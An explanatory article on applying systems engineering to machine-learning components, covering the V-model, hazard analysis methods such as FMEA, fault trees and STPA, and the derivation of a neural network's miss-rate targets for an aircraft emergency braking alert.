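# Systems engineering for machine-learning systems: hazard identification, requirements traceability and redundancy

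## The systems engineering lifecycle and what a learned component changes

Systems engineering takes a complex product from the first statement of a need to its retirement. Specialists build the parts of an aircraft or a railway, while systems engineers work out what the whole must do, divide that work among the parts, and check the assembled result. If the product can injure people, they also identify hazards, record which parts of the design and which tests address each safety requirement, and decide where to provide a second way of doing a job in case the first fails. Engineers developed these practices for parts whose behaviour people designed. Many products now include a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images, and some of the practices are poorly suited to it.

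The term "systems engineering" came from the telephone industry, though accounts differ on the date. *A Brief History of Systems Engineering*, by Cloutier and Pennotti, traces the first known use to a talk that Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories gave to the Royal Society of London in March 1950. Kelly described a department, equal in rank to research, that decided which new telephone systems to develop and set their broad plans. The field's professional body, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), dates the term to Bell in the early 1940s, but it cites works from 1956 and later, so the earlier date may rest on recollection. In 1956 Kenneth Schlager of General Motors still could find no agreed definition of the term. According to Cloutier and Pennotti, practice stayed informal until July 1969, when the US Air Force published MIL-STD-499, the first formal systems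 engineering process.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), which engineers know as 15288, is the process standard that now governs the field. It describes 30 processes. Two cover agreements between buyer and supplier, six cover the organisation that hosts the project, eight cover managing the work, and fourteen cover the technical work, from analysing the mission to disposing of the product. The standard does not prescribe a life cycle model or development method. A project may run the processes in parallel, repeat them, and apply them again to each part of the system.

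### The V-model

Engineers often draw the technical processes as a letter V. *Reference Report on System Engineering* (Arbaretier, Gava and colleagues, 2021) uses this diagram for PRISSMA, a French project on the safety of autonomous vehicles, and follows an earlier edition of the standard. The steps of the V are easier to follow with one of the report's cases, a fleet of driverless shuttles that a transport operator runs remotely on a dedicated road, where a pedestrian may still stray into the path.

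The left arm of the V starts at the top with the needs of the stakeholders, meaning everyone with an interest in the system. The operator wants a reliable service, and people near the road don't want to be hit. One level down, engineers turn these needs into measurable system requirements, such as "From any speed up to 30 km/h, the shuttle shall stop at least two metres short of a person on its path." In the architecture step, they divide the work of meeting each requirement among the cameras, pedestrian detector, brake controller and brakes. In detailed design, they describe each part closely enough to build it, and they build the parts at the point of the V.

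The right arm of the V goes up through the same levels. Integration joins the parts and tests whether they work together as the architecture specifies. Verification compares the assembled shuttle with the system requirements. Validation checks whether the shuttle does what the stakeholders need in its real setting. Arbaretier and colleagues draw lines across the V from each of these checks to the corresponding step on the left, and label them traceability. Operation, maintenance and disposal follow at the far right.

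One V can sit inside another. If the shuttle's maker buys the pedestrian detector from a supplier, the supplier treats the detector as a system with its own requirements, architecture and tests, and the maker then integrates the finished detector into the shuttle. A learned component usually enters a product this way, as one of many parts whose requirements are derived from those of the whole product.

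Most of the safety work belongs on the left arm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual order: hazard analysis, risk assessment, the development of safeguards, the writing of safety requirements, and only then design, testing, maintenance and certification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how aviation looks for hazards in two passes. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. In a preliminary system safety assessment, they then examine a proposed architecture to determine which failures of its parts could cause those consequences.

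Engineers decide on redundancy during that second pass, because it is a property of the architecture. Pai points out that in a single-channel design, where the loss of any element disables the whole channel, each element must meet a stricter target than it would in a design with redundancy. Engineers therefore can't settle the targets for the elements until they have made this decision. They trace requirements throughout the lifecycle rather than in a separate step, starting with the first requirement and extending the trace with every design choice and test that follows.

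### The basic terms

A requirement is a checkable statement of what a system or part must do, or how well it must do it. The standard defines it more loosely, as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". The condition that a requirement be checkable comes from INCOSE's guide to writing requirements, which Arbaretier and colleagues quote at length. The two-metre stopping distance meets this condition, but "The shuttle shall be safe" does not, because it gives nothing specific to check.

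A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions, such as a shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected. In aviation the term is "failure condition", which Pai treats as a synonym. The failures behind a hazard include malfunctions, such as an alarm that sounds for no reason, as well as losses of function, such as an alarm that fails to sound. The standard defines risk as any "effect of uncertainty on objectives", good or bad. Safety engineers use the word more narrowly, for the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity.

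Verification checks that a product meets its requirements, while validation checks that those requirements were right for its intended use. If nobody wrote a requirement about cyclists overtaking the shuttle, the shuttle could pass every verification test and still be unfit for the road. Likewise, a learned component can reach its accuracy target on a test set even though the target or the test set was the wrong one.

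The standard defines safety as an expectation that holds "under defined conditions". For an automated system, those conditions are the operating domain, often called the operational design domain, which is the described range in which designers intend the system to work. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system that operates only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Evidence about a system's safety no longer applies outside its domain.

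### Why hardware gets a probability and software gets a level

A brake hose fails by wearing out. Nobody can say which hose will burst or when, but a manufacturer can test thousands of them, count the failures and calculate a failure rate per hour. Engineers call this random failure. A mistake in a program causes systematic failure. The mistake does nothing until a particular input or state triggers it, and then the same trigger causes the same failure every time, in every copy of the program. Installing two identical copies therefore gives no protection against the mistake.

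Civil aviation handles the two kinds separately. For hardware, engineers set a safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of a hazardous event, and show by calculation that the design meets it. For software, they set an assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Pai explains that the prevailing guidelines for airborne software and programmable hardware deliberately avoid failure probabilities and focus on finding and correcting development errors. An assurance level therefore can't be converted into a failure rate.

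In aviation guidance, the more severe a failure condition is, the lower its permitted probability and the higher the assurance level. A failure condition is minor if it slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers physical discomfort or slightly adds to the crew's workload, and its permitted probability is one in a thousand per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes its methods as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show compliance with the rule for aircraft equipment and systems.

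The separation shows in the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could produce a hazard. Engineers assign probabilities to the hardware failures in the tree, then multiply or add them to calculate the probability of the hazard. Recommended practice leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree. Engineers instead decide whether to accept the software based on how rigorously it was developed.

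### What learning changes

A learned component is a trained model and the processing before and after it, treated as one part of a system. Programmers write a conventional component to meet a specification, whereas an algorithm constructs the model in a learned component from examples. An inspector will therefore find no line of code in the model that implements "detect pedestrians".

The National Academies hold that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written functional specification that a traditional component has. Nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a car. Designers can still specify how often the model may miss one. Engineers therefore still write performance requirements, but the training data replaces much of the description of what the component should do, and they have to specify how much data to collect and along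 which dimensions, such as weather, it must vary. The examples can never cover every combination of inputs, so safety depends on the assumption that the model will respond sensibly to inputs between the ones it trained on. The National Academies consider this hard to ensure for some algorithms.

Some error is also expected from the start. Part of it comes from the environment, where fog hides things and distant objects are ambiguous. The rest comes from learning. Training favours common cases over rare ones, human annotators mislabel images, and a model may learn an accidental pattern. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because statistical training discounts rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance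 across all operating conditions. A system with such a component may still reach its safety objective if other parts catch the errors. The National Academies therefore treat the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the resulting error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design.

Their proposals keep the shape of the V but change its contents. In the requirements step, designers first divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway, and set data needs for each. At the point of the V, data collection and training replace much of the coding. On the right arm, testers measure error rates for each scenario on data that a separate team has gathered. Engineers can no longer finish the left arm before collecting any data or training any models. To choose a realistic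 accuracy target, they need a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, and drawing one requires some data and trained models.

### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

In this setting, a component is probabilistic if engineers can express its compliance with its requirements only as a probability, but many such components contain no randomness in use. Once training has ended and the model no longer changes, a typical image classifier is deterministic. It always produces the same answer for the same image, whether right or wrong. By the definitions above, its failures are therefore systematic, like those of ordinary software.

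Pai's argument for giving it a failure probability anyway is that chance enters through the inputs. Nobody controls which images the camera will deliver, but some are more frequent than others. Write Pr(x) for the probability that input x arrives, and let 1(x) equal 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. This is the share of wrong answers that the model would give over an endless run of inputs arriving with those frequencies. For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.

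A hypothetical detector that misses a sign whenever the sun is low behind it, and never otherwise, has a failure probability of 0.01 on a route where such images make up 1% of the total. On a route where they make up 4%, the same model has a failure probability of 0.04. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its operating domain. For this reason, Pai treats a careful account of how often each kind of input occurs as a key part of describing the domain, and warns that the failure probability stays constant only as long as those frequencies do.

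The formula also applies to conventional software. A program with a bug gives wrong answers on some set of inputs, and researchers in software reliability have long estimated its probability of failure on demand in much the same way. Engineers correct each error they find in conventional code, aiming to leave no inputs on which it fails. They know that a learned model will still fail on some inputs and that they cannot list them, so they have to limit the total probability of those inputs. Pai therefore includes the model's insufficient performance alongside hardware failures in the fault tree of an aircraft emergency braking system, and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Pai also expects aviation authorities to require both an assurance level and a safety objective for learned components, though the industry's guidelines were still in preparation in 2025.

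A failure probability also differs from the confidence score that many classifiers attach to each answer. A score of 0.99 is the model's own estimate for one input. It can be trusted only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with that score are right 99% of the time under real conditions.

Generative models, such as those that write text, add a second source of chance. They usually draw each piece of their output at random from a range of candidates, so the same prompt can yield a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Pai's definition covers only fixed models whose input determines the output, but it is easy to extend in theory by replacing the 0 or 1 for each input x with q(x), the probability that an output drawn for x will be wrong. In practice, a tester can estimate q(x) only by running the same prompt many times, whereas a fixed sign detector needs only one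 run per image because a second would give the same result.

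## Identifying hazards before the design is fixed

Engineers try to find hazards while they can still change the architecture. In an aircraft emergency braking system, for example, they can add a second camera or leave the brakes to the pilot. Once the hardware exists, they may be able to do little more than add a warning to the manual. Engineers use four main methods to find hazards, and the braking system can serve as an example for each.

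### The braking system

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original case study, which Pai later revised. The system helps pilots stay out of areas marked with No Entry signs while taxiing, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses the aircraft's path.

A forward-facing camera sends video to the learned component. The component's first stage turns the video into images like those used in training. A neural network then classifies each image by whether it shows a No Entry sign. The last stage combines 12 of these results and confirms a sign if enough of them are positive. After a confirmation, a braking controller alerts the flight warning system, which warns the crew. The controller can also command the brakes directly, but Pai analyses only the alert.

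At top taxiing speed, the system has only 1.2 seconds to detect and confirm the sign. Pai lists a top speed of 30 knots (about 15 metres per second), a detection distance of 85 metres, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves 19 metres for detection and confirmation. At about ten images a second, the system captures about 12 images in that distance.

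### Functional hazard assessment

A functional hazard assessment starts from a list of what the product must do. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. The answer can depend on circumstances. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) reworks an example from ARP4761, aviation's guide to safety assessment, in which analysts record the relevant flight phases and conditions such as a wet or icy runway. They then describe the worst credible effect on the aircraft and its occupants, and rate its severity. The output is a list of failure conditions, each with a severity rating and the safety objective that rating determines.

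A team can do all of this without knowing how the function will work inside, so it can finish a first version of the analysis before deciding whether to use a neural network. However, the list of functions can leave out people. The 2017 paper adds the flight crew, ground crew, runway and environment to the analysis and looks for ways they affect each other. One cause it identifies is inadequate training for runway emergencies, which would not appear in a list of aircraft functions.

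Dmitriev and colleagues identified two relevant failure conditions for the braking system: the crew loses the alert without knowing it, or the alert malfunctions. They rated both as minor, which gives each an objective of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Although the system is meant to stop aircraft from entering forbidden areas, Pai justifies the rating on the grounds that pilots already look for the signs and slow down, so the alert is an extra layer of protection for a distracted crew.

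The same network could need a far stricter rating in another product. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a closely related detector that can inform the pilots or serve as a safety monitor that enables cockpit warnings or automatic braking. Aviation's assurance levels run from A, the most demanding, to E, and minor failure conditions usually call for level D. The researchers upgraded their detector to level C. If its output fed directly into a system that controls the aircraft autonomously, it could need level B or A, depending on the aircraft's category.

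### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from parts to consequences. It needs a proposed design, because analysts start by listing the parts. They write down the ways each part can fail and, for each failure, the causes, the effects on neighbouring parts and the whole product, and how anyone would notice. Many teams also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the highest scores first. The output is a long table and a list of design changes.

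A row for the braking system's camera might list "image frozen" as the failure mode and a failed video chip as the cause. The network would then keep receiving the same image of an empty taxiway, and the crew would get no alert. A sensible remedy is to check that successive images differ while the aircraft is moving.

The table is harder to fill in for the network because its millions of numerical weights are not parts with known ways of failing, and studying them one at a time would reveal very little. Analysts can still treat the whole network as one part and list its wrong outputs, such as a missed sign, a false detection or a late answer. This captures the effects but does little to explain the causes. Analysts using FMEA also consider one failure at a time, so they can miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination.

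### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree handles combinations. Analysts put one failure condition at the top, ask what could directly cause it, and repeat the question for each cause until they reach events to which they can assign a probability. They join the causes with gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For two independent causes A and B,

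P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) ≈ P(A) + P(B).

The approximation holds when both probabilities are small. If the two causes can never occur together, the sum is exact.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera fails on 1 flight in 10,000 and the network misses a sign on 3 in 10,000. Either event leaves the crew without an alert, so an OR gate gives a chance of about 4 in 10,000. If the pilots overlook a sign on 1 flight in 100, an AND gate gives a chance of about 4 in a million that they overlook it and also get no alert. That figure depends heavily on the two events being independent. Fog that hides the sign from the pilots may also hide it from the camera. If every missing alert occurred when fog also hid the sign from the pilots, the chance would be about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

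Pai's revised tree for a malfunctioning alert consists of OR gates, because any one fault along the chain is enough to spoil the result. In outline, it looks like this:

- The alert malfunctions (objective: 1 in 1,000 per flight hour).
  - Hardware fails at random.
  - The flight warning system gives a wrong indication.
  - The braking controller malfunctions because the learned component gives it a wrong answer.
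    - The component confirms a sign that is not there.
    - The component fails to confirm a sign that is there (budget: 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation).

As usual, the tree leaves out programming errors in the controller and the warning system.

The budget at the bottom comes from the original study, which allowed the learned component 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. The study assumed an average flight of four hours, which makes the objective at the top about 4 in 1,000 per flight, and gave the component a tenth of that. It also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so it halved the budget to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this figure per taxi operation, which fits one sign on the way out and one on the way in. Engineers can use the tree to divide the objective among the causes, then combine the resulting budgets to check that the total stays within the objective. Pai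 then uses the component's budget to derive how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

While revising the tree, Pai found an error in the original. Dmitriev and colleagues had listed only the false alert as a malfunction and had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. But an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both running normally. The distinction matters because a self-test can detect a failed controller but not a sign missed by the network on a working one.

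The error did not change the numbers, because both failure conditions had the same severity and Pai kept the original budgets to make comparison easier. Had the severities differed, the missed sign could have been given the wrong objective, and the arithmetic would still have looked correct. A fault tree depends on its list of failure conditions, and the mistake in this list concerned a distinction that matters more with learned components. When older equipment gives no output, the cause is often a broken part, whereas a learned detector can also give no output because it has processed the scene and reached the wrong result.

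### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of an accident model by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Leveson argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with poor control or unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). STPA therefore starts by examining how the system is controlled rather than which parts are broken.

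Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision between an aircraft and a vehicle, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft moving into a restricted area. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, what they control and what information they get back. In the braking system, the crew controls the brakes, the braking controller can alert the crew, and the camera sends information to the controller.

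For each control action in the diagram, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the alert, these are:

- the controller gives no alert as the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign;
- it gives an alert where there is no sign, and the crew brakes hard in front of another aircraft;
- it gives the alert too late for the aircraft to stop;
- it ends the alert before the crew has noticed it.

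Each unsafe control action becomes a safety constraint, for example "The controller shall give the alert while the aircraft can still stop before the sign." Finally, analysts write scenarios that explain how someone or something could violate the constraint. The network may miss the sign, the crew may ignore a correct alert after a week of false ones, or the crew may come to rely on the alert and watch less carefully for signs. No component fails in the last scenario, but it undermines the assumption that justified the "minor" rating.

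STPA produces constraints and scenarios but no probabilities, so it can't show that a design meets a probability objective of 1 in 1,000. A fault tree can show this, but only for the causes the analysts included. Using STPA first gives them more causes to consider.

### Hazards with nothing broken

Every part of a product can work as built and the product can still be not good enough for the scene in front of it, as when it misses a sign in low sun. One defence is to switch the system off outside its operating domain, but the National Academies point out that the check for this may itself depend on cameras and a learned model, for instance to recognise fog, and will then make mistakes too. New things also appear inside the domain, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the team collected its training data.

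The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate, as well as misuse that the maker could have foreseen, while ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who apply ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that expose a weakness. For a pedestrian detector, these might include low sun or a person carrying a large box.

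ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. When developers know a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the sensor, retrain the model or restrict the function, then test whether the change worked. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder to address. Developers search for them with varied road tests and simulation, and keep looking after the vehicle goes on sale. They can never show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

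ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components. ISO issued it as a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and look for ways its outputs could fall short. They trace each shortfall to possible causes, such as a gap in the training data, and set out the evidence in a safety case. In the braking example, a developer who found that the network missed signs in low sun would have to trace the problem to the training images and decide whether to collect more, change the camera or limit when the system may operate.

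### Trials on learned systems

The US Navy has tried functional hazard assessment on a fictional system with many learned components. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes two walking robots that each carry a hazardous package to the same person. A neural network recognises the recipient, and delivery to anyone else counts as a catastrophic mishap. The team based the design on real naval research but was still building the software when it published the paper.

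They found no gap in how the method rates a function's importance to safety. The rating depends on what the function controls and how bad its failure would be, and neither changes because the function is learned. This is the team's judgement about a system it invented, but the reasoning is sound. It also fits the braking system, where the original analysts misclassified the ways the alert could fail.

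At the next step, the Navy team had difficulty applying the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. The standard bases the amount of checking software needs on the severity of a possible failure and the software's degree of control. If a failure could be catastrophic and the software acts autonomously, developers must analyse its code, for example by testing whether each condition in the program affects the outcome. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that this would probably be impossible for a learned function. The standard does not require this analysis if an independent safeguard shares control.

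They therefore recommend that teams add three questions to the assessment, asking whether the function learned from approximate or incomplete data, whether ordinary code could do the job, and whether the function needs to act without a person or a conventional device checking it. Three further recommendations concern the more detailed analysis of subsystems, where developers should ask what corrupted inputs would do to the model and whether the training data resembles the conditions of use. Much of this advice would give the model less authority. That is useful if the safeguard works, but it leaves open how to gain confidence in the model itself.

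Other researchers have applied the methods to harms beyond physical injury. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners about using FMEA and STPA for the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees valued the structure but expected difficulty fitting it into a fast-moving industry. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), also by Rismani and colleagues, applied both methods to text-to-image models and found hazards in data preparation, in the links between models and in how people used the product. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, by Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), adapted an early-stage hazard analysis to recruitment at a machinery company and a university. It found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the steps and other elements of the process. Staff considered the hazards relevant and most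 of the proposed remedies appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might make the remedies hard to carry out. Researchers have since applied STPA to the companies that develop frontier AI models.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is slow because analysts must ask all four questions about every control action, and several groups now use language models for part of it. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool in which a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping a question, but if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots for that controller.

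With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version measured agreement between the models by comparing the labels they gave their findings, and it reported total disagreement even when two models had described the same controller in different words. Tetteh and colleagues switched to counting shared words. When they compared meanings instead, the share of matching findings rose by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Measured agreement between models therefore depends heavily on how their findings are compared.

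They also ran the tool on its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 principles they had written for it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all 8 about how the tool runs. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the content principles and 3 of the others. In a separate test on 20 adversarial cases, adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

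The developers evaluated their own tool, using a program that searches for telltale wording to decide whether a principle was present. A language model judge's ratings agreed only modestly with the program's (κ = 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The scores therefore indicate that stronger models cover more of the expected topics, but they don't measure how many of the hazards are real or how many the tool missed that an experienced team would have found. For now, the evidence better supports having a model draft a long list of hazards for engineers to correct.

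### Is early discovery cheaper?

The usual economic argument for early hazard analysis is that mistakes found later cost more to fix. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the increase for NASA. They considered projects that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, and used three methods: adding up the costs of individual repairs, breaking down total project costs, and working through a hypothetical project. They estimated that a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix immediately costs at least 29 units, and possibly more than 1,500, once the product is in operation.

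Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the same effect in records from 171 software projects and did not find it. The projects' developers had logged their work in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The table compares the study's median repair times for requirements defects with NASA's estimates.

| When the team fixes a requirements error | Relative cost, Stecklein and colleagues | Median time, Menzies and colleagues |
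|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 13 minutes (review) |
| Design | 3–8 | 10 minutes (review) |
| Building or coding | 7–16 | 13 minutes (code inspection) |
| Integration and testing | 21–78 | 33 minutes (integration test), 24 minutes (system test) |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | No data |

The roughly 2.5-fold increase at integration was not statistically significant. The only significant difference for any kind of defect in the study was that errors from the planning phase took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review. The increase was similar among the slowest repairs. At the 90th percentile, a requirements defect took 42 minutes to fix in review and 126 in system testing.

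Menzies and colleagues also traced the published evidence for the effect and found much of it weak. The NASA paper cites nine sets of figures from earlier literature, but only one uses data from real projects, and four come from made-up examples. This weakens the background to NASA's estimates more than the estimates themselves, which the team produced using its own three methods. Belief in the effect is still strong. Practitioners in a small survey agreed more with the claim that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early than with any of the 10 other common claims about software, though only 16 of them rated it.

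The two studies looked at very different work. The median software project lasted two months, had a team of six and produced about 4,200 lines of code. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent reviews. Two of the study's authors worked for the organization that developed it. The records stop before delivery, so they omit the stage where NASA's figures are highest, and they do not separate serious defects from trivial ones. About a quarter of the fixes concerned documentation. Repair times also varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate increase, although it could hardly have missed a fiftyfold one. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large or high-assurance systems, and that a bad early decision about the architecture of something like an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to reverse.

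*The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) reports a survey by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute recruited development projects through three professional bodies and asked them anonymously about their engineering practices, their performance and the difficulty of the work (Carnegie Mellon University, *A Business Case for SE*, 2012). *The Business Case for Systems Engineering*, a summary from NDIA, the US defence industry association that took part, reports strong statistical relationships between good practice and good performance, with notable differences between harder and easier projects. The survey can't show that the practices caused the success, because well-run organisations may follow good practices and also perform well for other reasons. It also didn't separate the effect of finding hazards early from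 the effects of other systems engineering work.

The evidence therefore supports early analysis most strongly for decisions that hardware makes expensive to reverse, such as the number of cameras on an aircraft or the choice between alerting the pilot and applying the brakes. For software that a team can change and retest in an afternoon, there is little evidence for a general rule that late fixes cost many times more. Learned components can be easy or hard to change. If addressing a hazard requires only a different weighting of existing images, retraining may be quick. If it requires thousands of images of signs at night and the team has photographed airports only by day, the team has to return to collect them.

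## Deriving a model's performance targets from a system hazard

The fault tree for the braking system allows the learned component 2 unconfirmed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. A team training a neural network can't use that figure directly, because the network classifies one image at a time and the team measures its performance as a share of images. Pai uses a short probability calculation to convert the figure into a lenient per-image target, which allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. The calculation depends on an assumption that does not hold for images from a moving camera.

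### From the budget to a miss rate

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the component collects 12 results from the network, each a detection or a miss. It confirms the sign if at least 6 are detections, in any order, so it fails when there are 7 or more misses.

Suppose that the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and

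Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = 7 to i = 12. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the missed ones. For 7 misses there are 792 ways.

Pai finds that this probability equals the budget of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. At p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468, and the terms for 8 to 12 misses add another 0.0000034. The component would therefore fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. The result is very sensitive to p, and at a miss rate of 0.2 the component would fail on about 4 signs in 1,000, nearly 80 times as many as at 0.1.

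The limit for the network's true miss rate is 0.124, but a team can never observe that rate in service and has to estimate it from test images. Pai therefore sets a stricter limit of 0.1 for the test result, so the estimate can be somewhat too optimistic without breaking the budget. The value 0.1 is chosen rather than derived. Pai allows an estimation error of half the gap between the two limits, which requires at least 26,393 independent samples.

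The confirmation threshold is also a choice, and the tolerable miss rate depends heavily on it. The same formula gives these values for the neighbouring thresholds:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets the budget | Failures to confirm at a miss rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.083 | 54 in 100,000 |
| 6 | about 0.124 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 5 | about 0.173 | 0.3 in 100,000 |

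In the original case study, Dmitriev and colleagues chose a threshold of 5 and allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each one rarely fails. The approximation fits poorly here because there are only twelve images and the miss rate is almost one in five. Pai considers the justification for these choices weak, though the original study acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. With a threshold of 5 and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives about 4 failures in 10,000, which is twice the budget per taxi operation and happens to match the study's allowance for a whole flight.

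### The resulting requirements

Pai writes ten requirements, several of which state the same limit twice, once for misses and once for detections. Together they amount to the following:

- The component shall fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, which means a detection probability of at least 0.9998.
- The component shall confirm a sign when at least 6 of 12 results are detections, and shall not confirm it when at least 7 are misses.
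- The network shall miss a sign in a single image with a probability of at most 0.1.
- Over the whole operating domain, the network's true error rate on images of signs shall be at most 0.124.
- On the test set, the network's recall shall be at least 0.9. Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the network finds it.
- The proportion of misses in a set of 12 results shall not exceed 0.187.

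The last figure is the expected proportion of misses plus one standard deviation. It can't sensibly be a limit on every set of 12 images, because three misses exceed it, and a network that missed images at random at a rate of exactly one in ten would miss three or more in about 11% of sets.

The derivation is useful because it gives a reason for every number. An engineer can trace the required recall of 0.9 back through the voting rule and the fault tree to an alert that fails to sound. That requirement is specific to this aircraft and this architecture. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson hold in *Implementing requirements using ML* that the system around a learned model must be able to tolerate an occasional wrong output, and the braking system does this by voting over 12 images.

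In theory, the vote is so effective that making the budget a hundred times smaller would only halve the tolerable miss rate, to about 0.06. This result depends entirely on treating the 12 images as independent chances to see the sign.

### Twelve images of the same sign

The aircraft covers only about 19 metres while the camera takes the 12 images, so the sign's apparent width grows by less than a third. The light, the viewing angle and any dirt on the sign hardly change. A network that misses the sign in the first image because of glare will probably miss it in the second too.

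A network might always miss one sign in ten, perhaps those with faded paint, and detect all the others in every image. If each sign appears in the same number of images, the network's recall is 0.9, which meets the per-image target. But the component fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times its budget. Even if the network consistently missed only 1 sign in 1,000, the component would fail at five times the budgeted rate, while those misses would lower recall by just 0.001.

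Correlation can also make the target too strict. Suppose a network misses each sign in the first five of its twelve images, where the sign looks smallest, and detects it in the other seven. Its recall is 0.58, yet the component confirms every sign. Pai describes the derived requirements as the minimum needed, but this network would meet the system objective without meeting them. When images are correlated, a recall of 0.9 is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the objective.

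*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated and calls the usual assumption of independence unrealistic. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates a car whose perception fails intermittently as it follows another vehicle. In these simulations, the length of the gaps without a detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. When the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even if it detected the other vehicle infrequently.

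Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) distinguish isolated errors from errors that persist across frames in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the EU's aviation regulator EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. Changing a single pixel might correct an isolated error, and because the next frame differs slightly, an error there is no more likely than usual. Errors come in runs when the network is working in a region where it had little training data or where the task is inherently harder. The binomial formula suits isolated errors, but runs are more dangerous, and an average over all test images can hide them.

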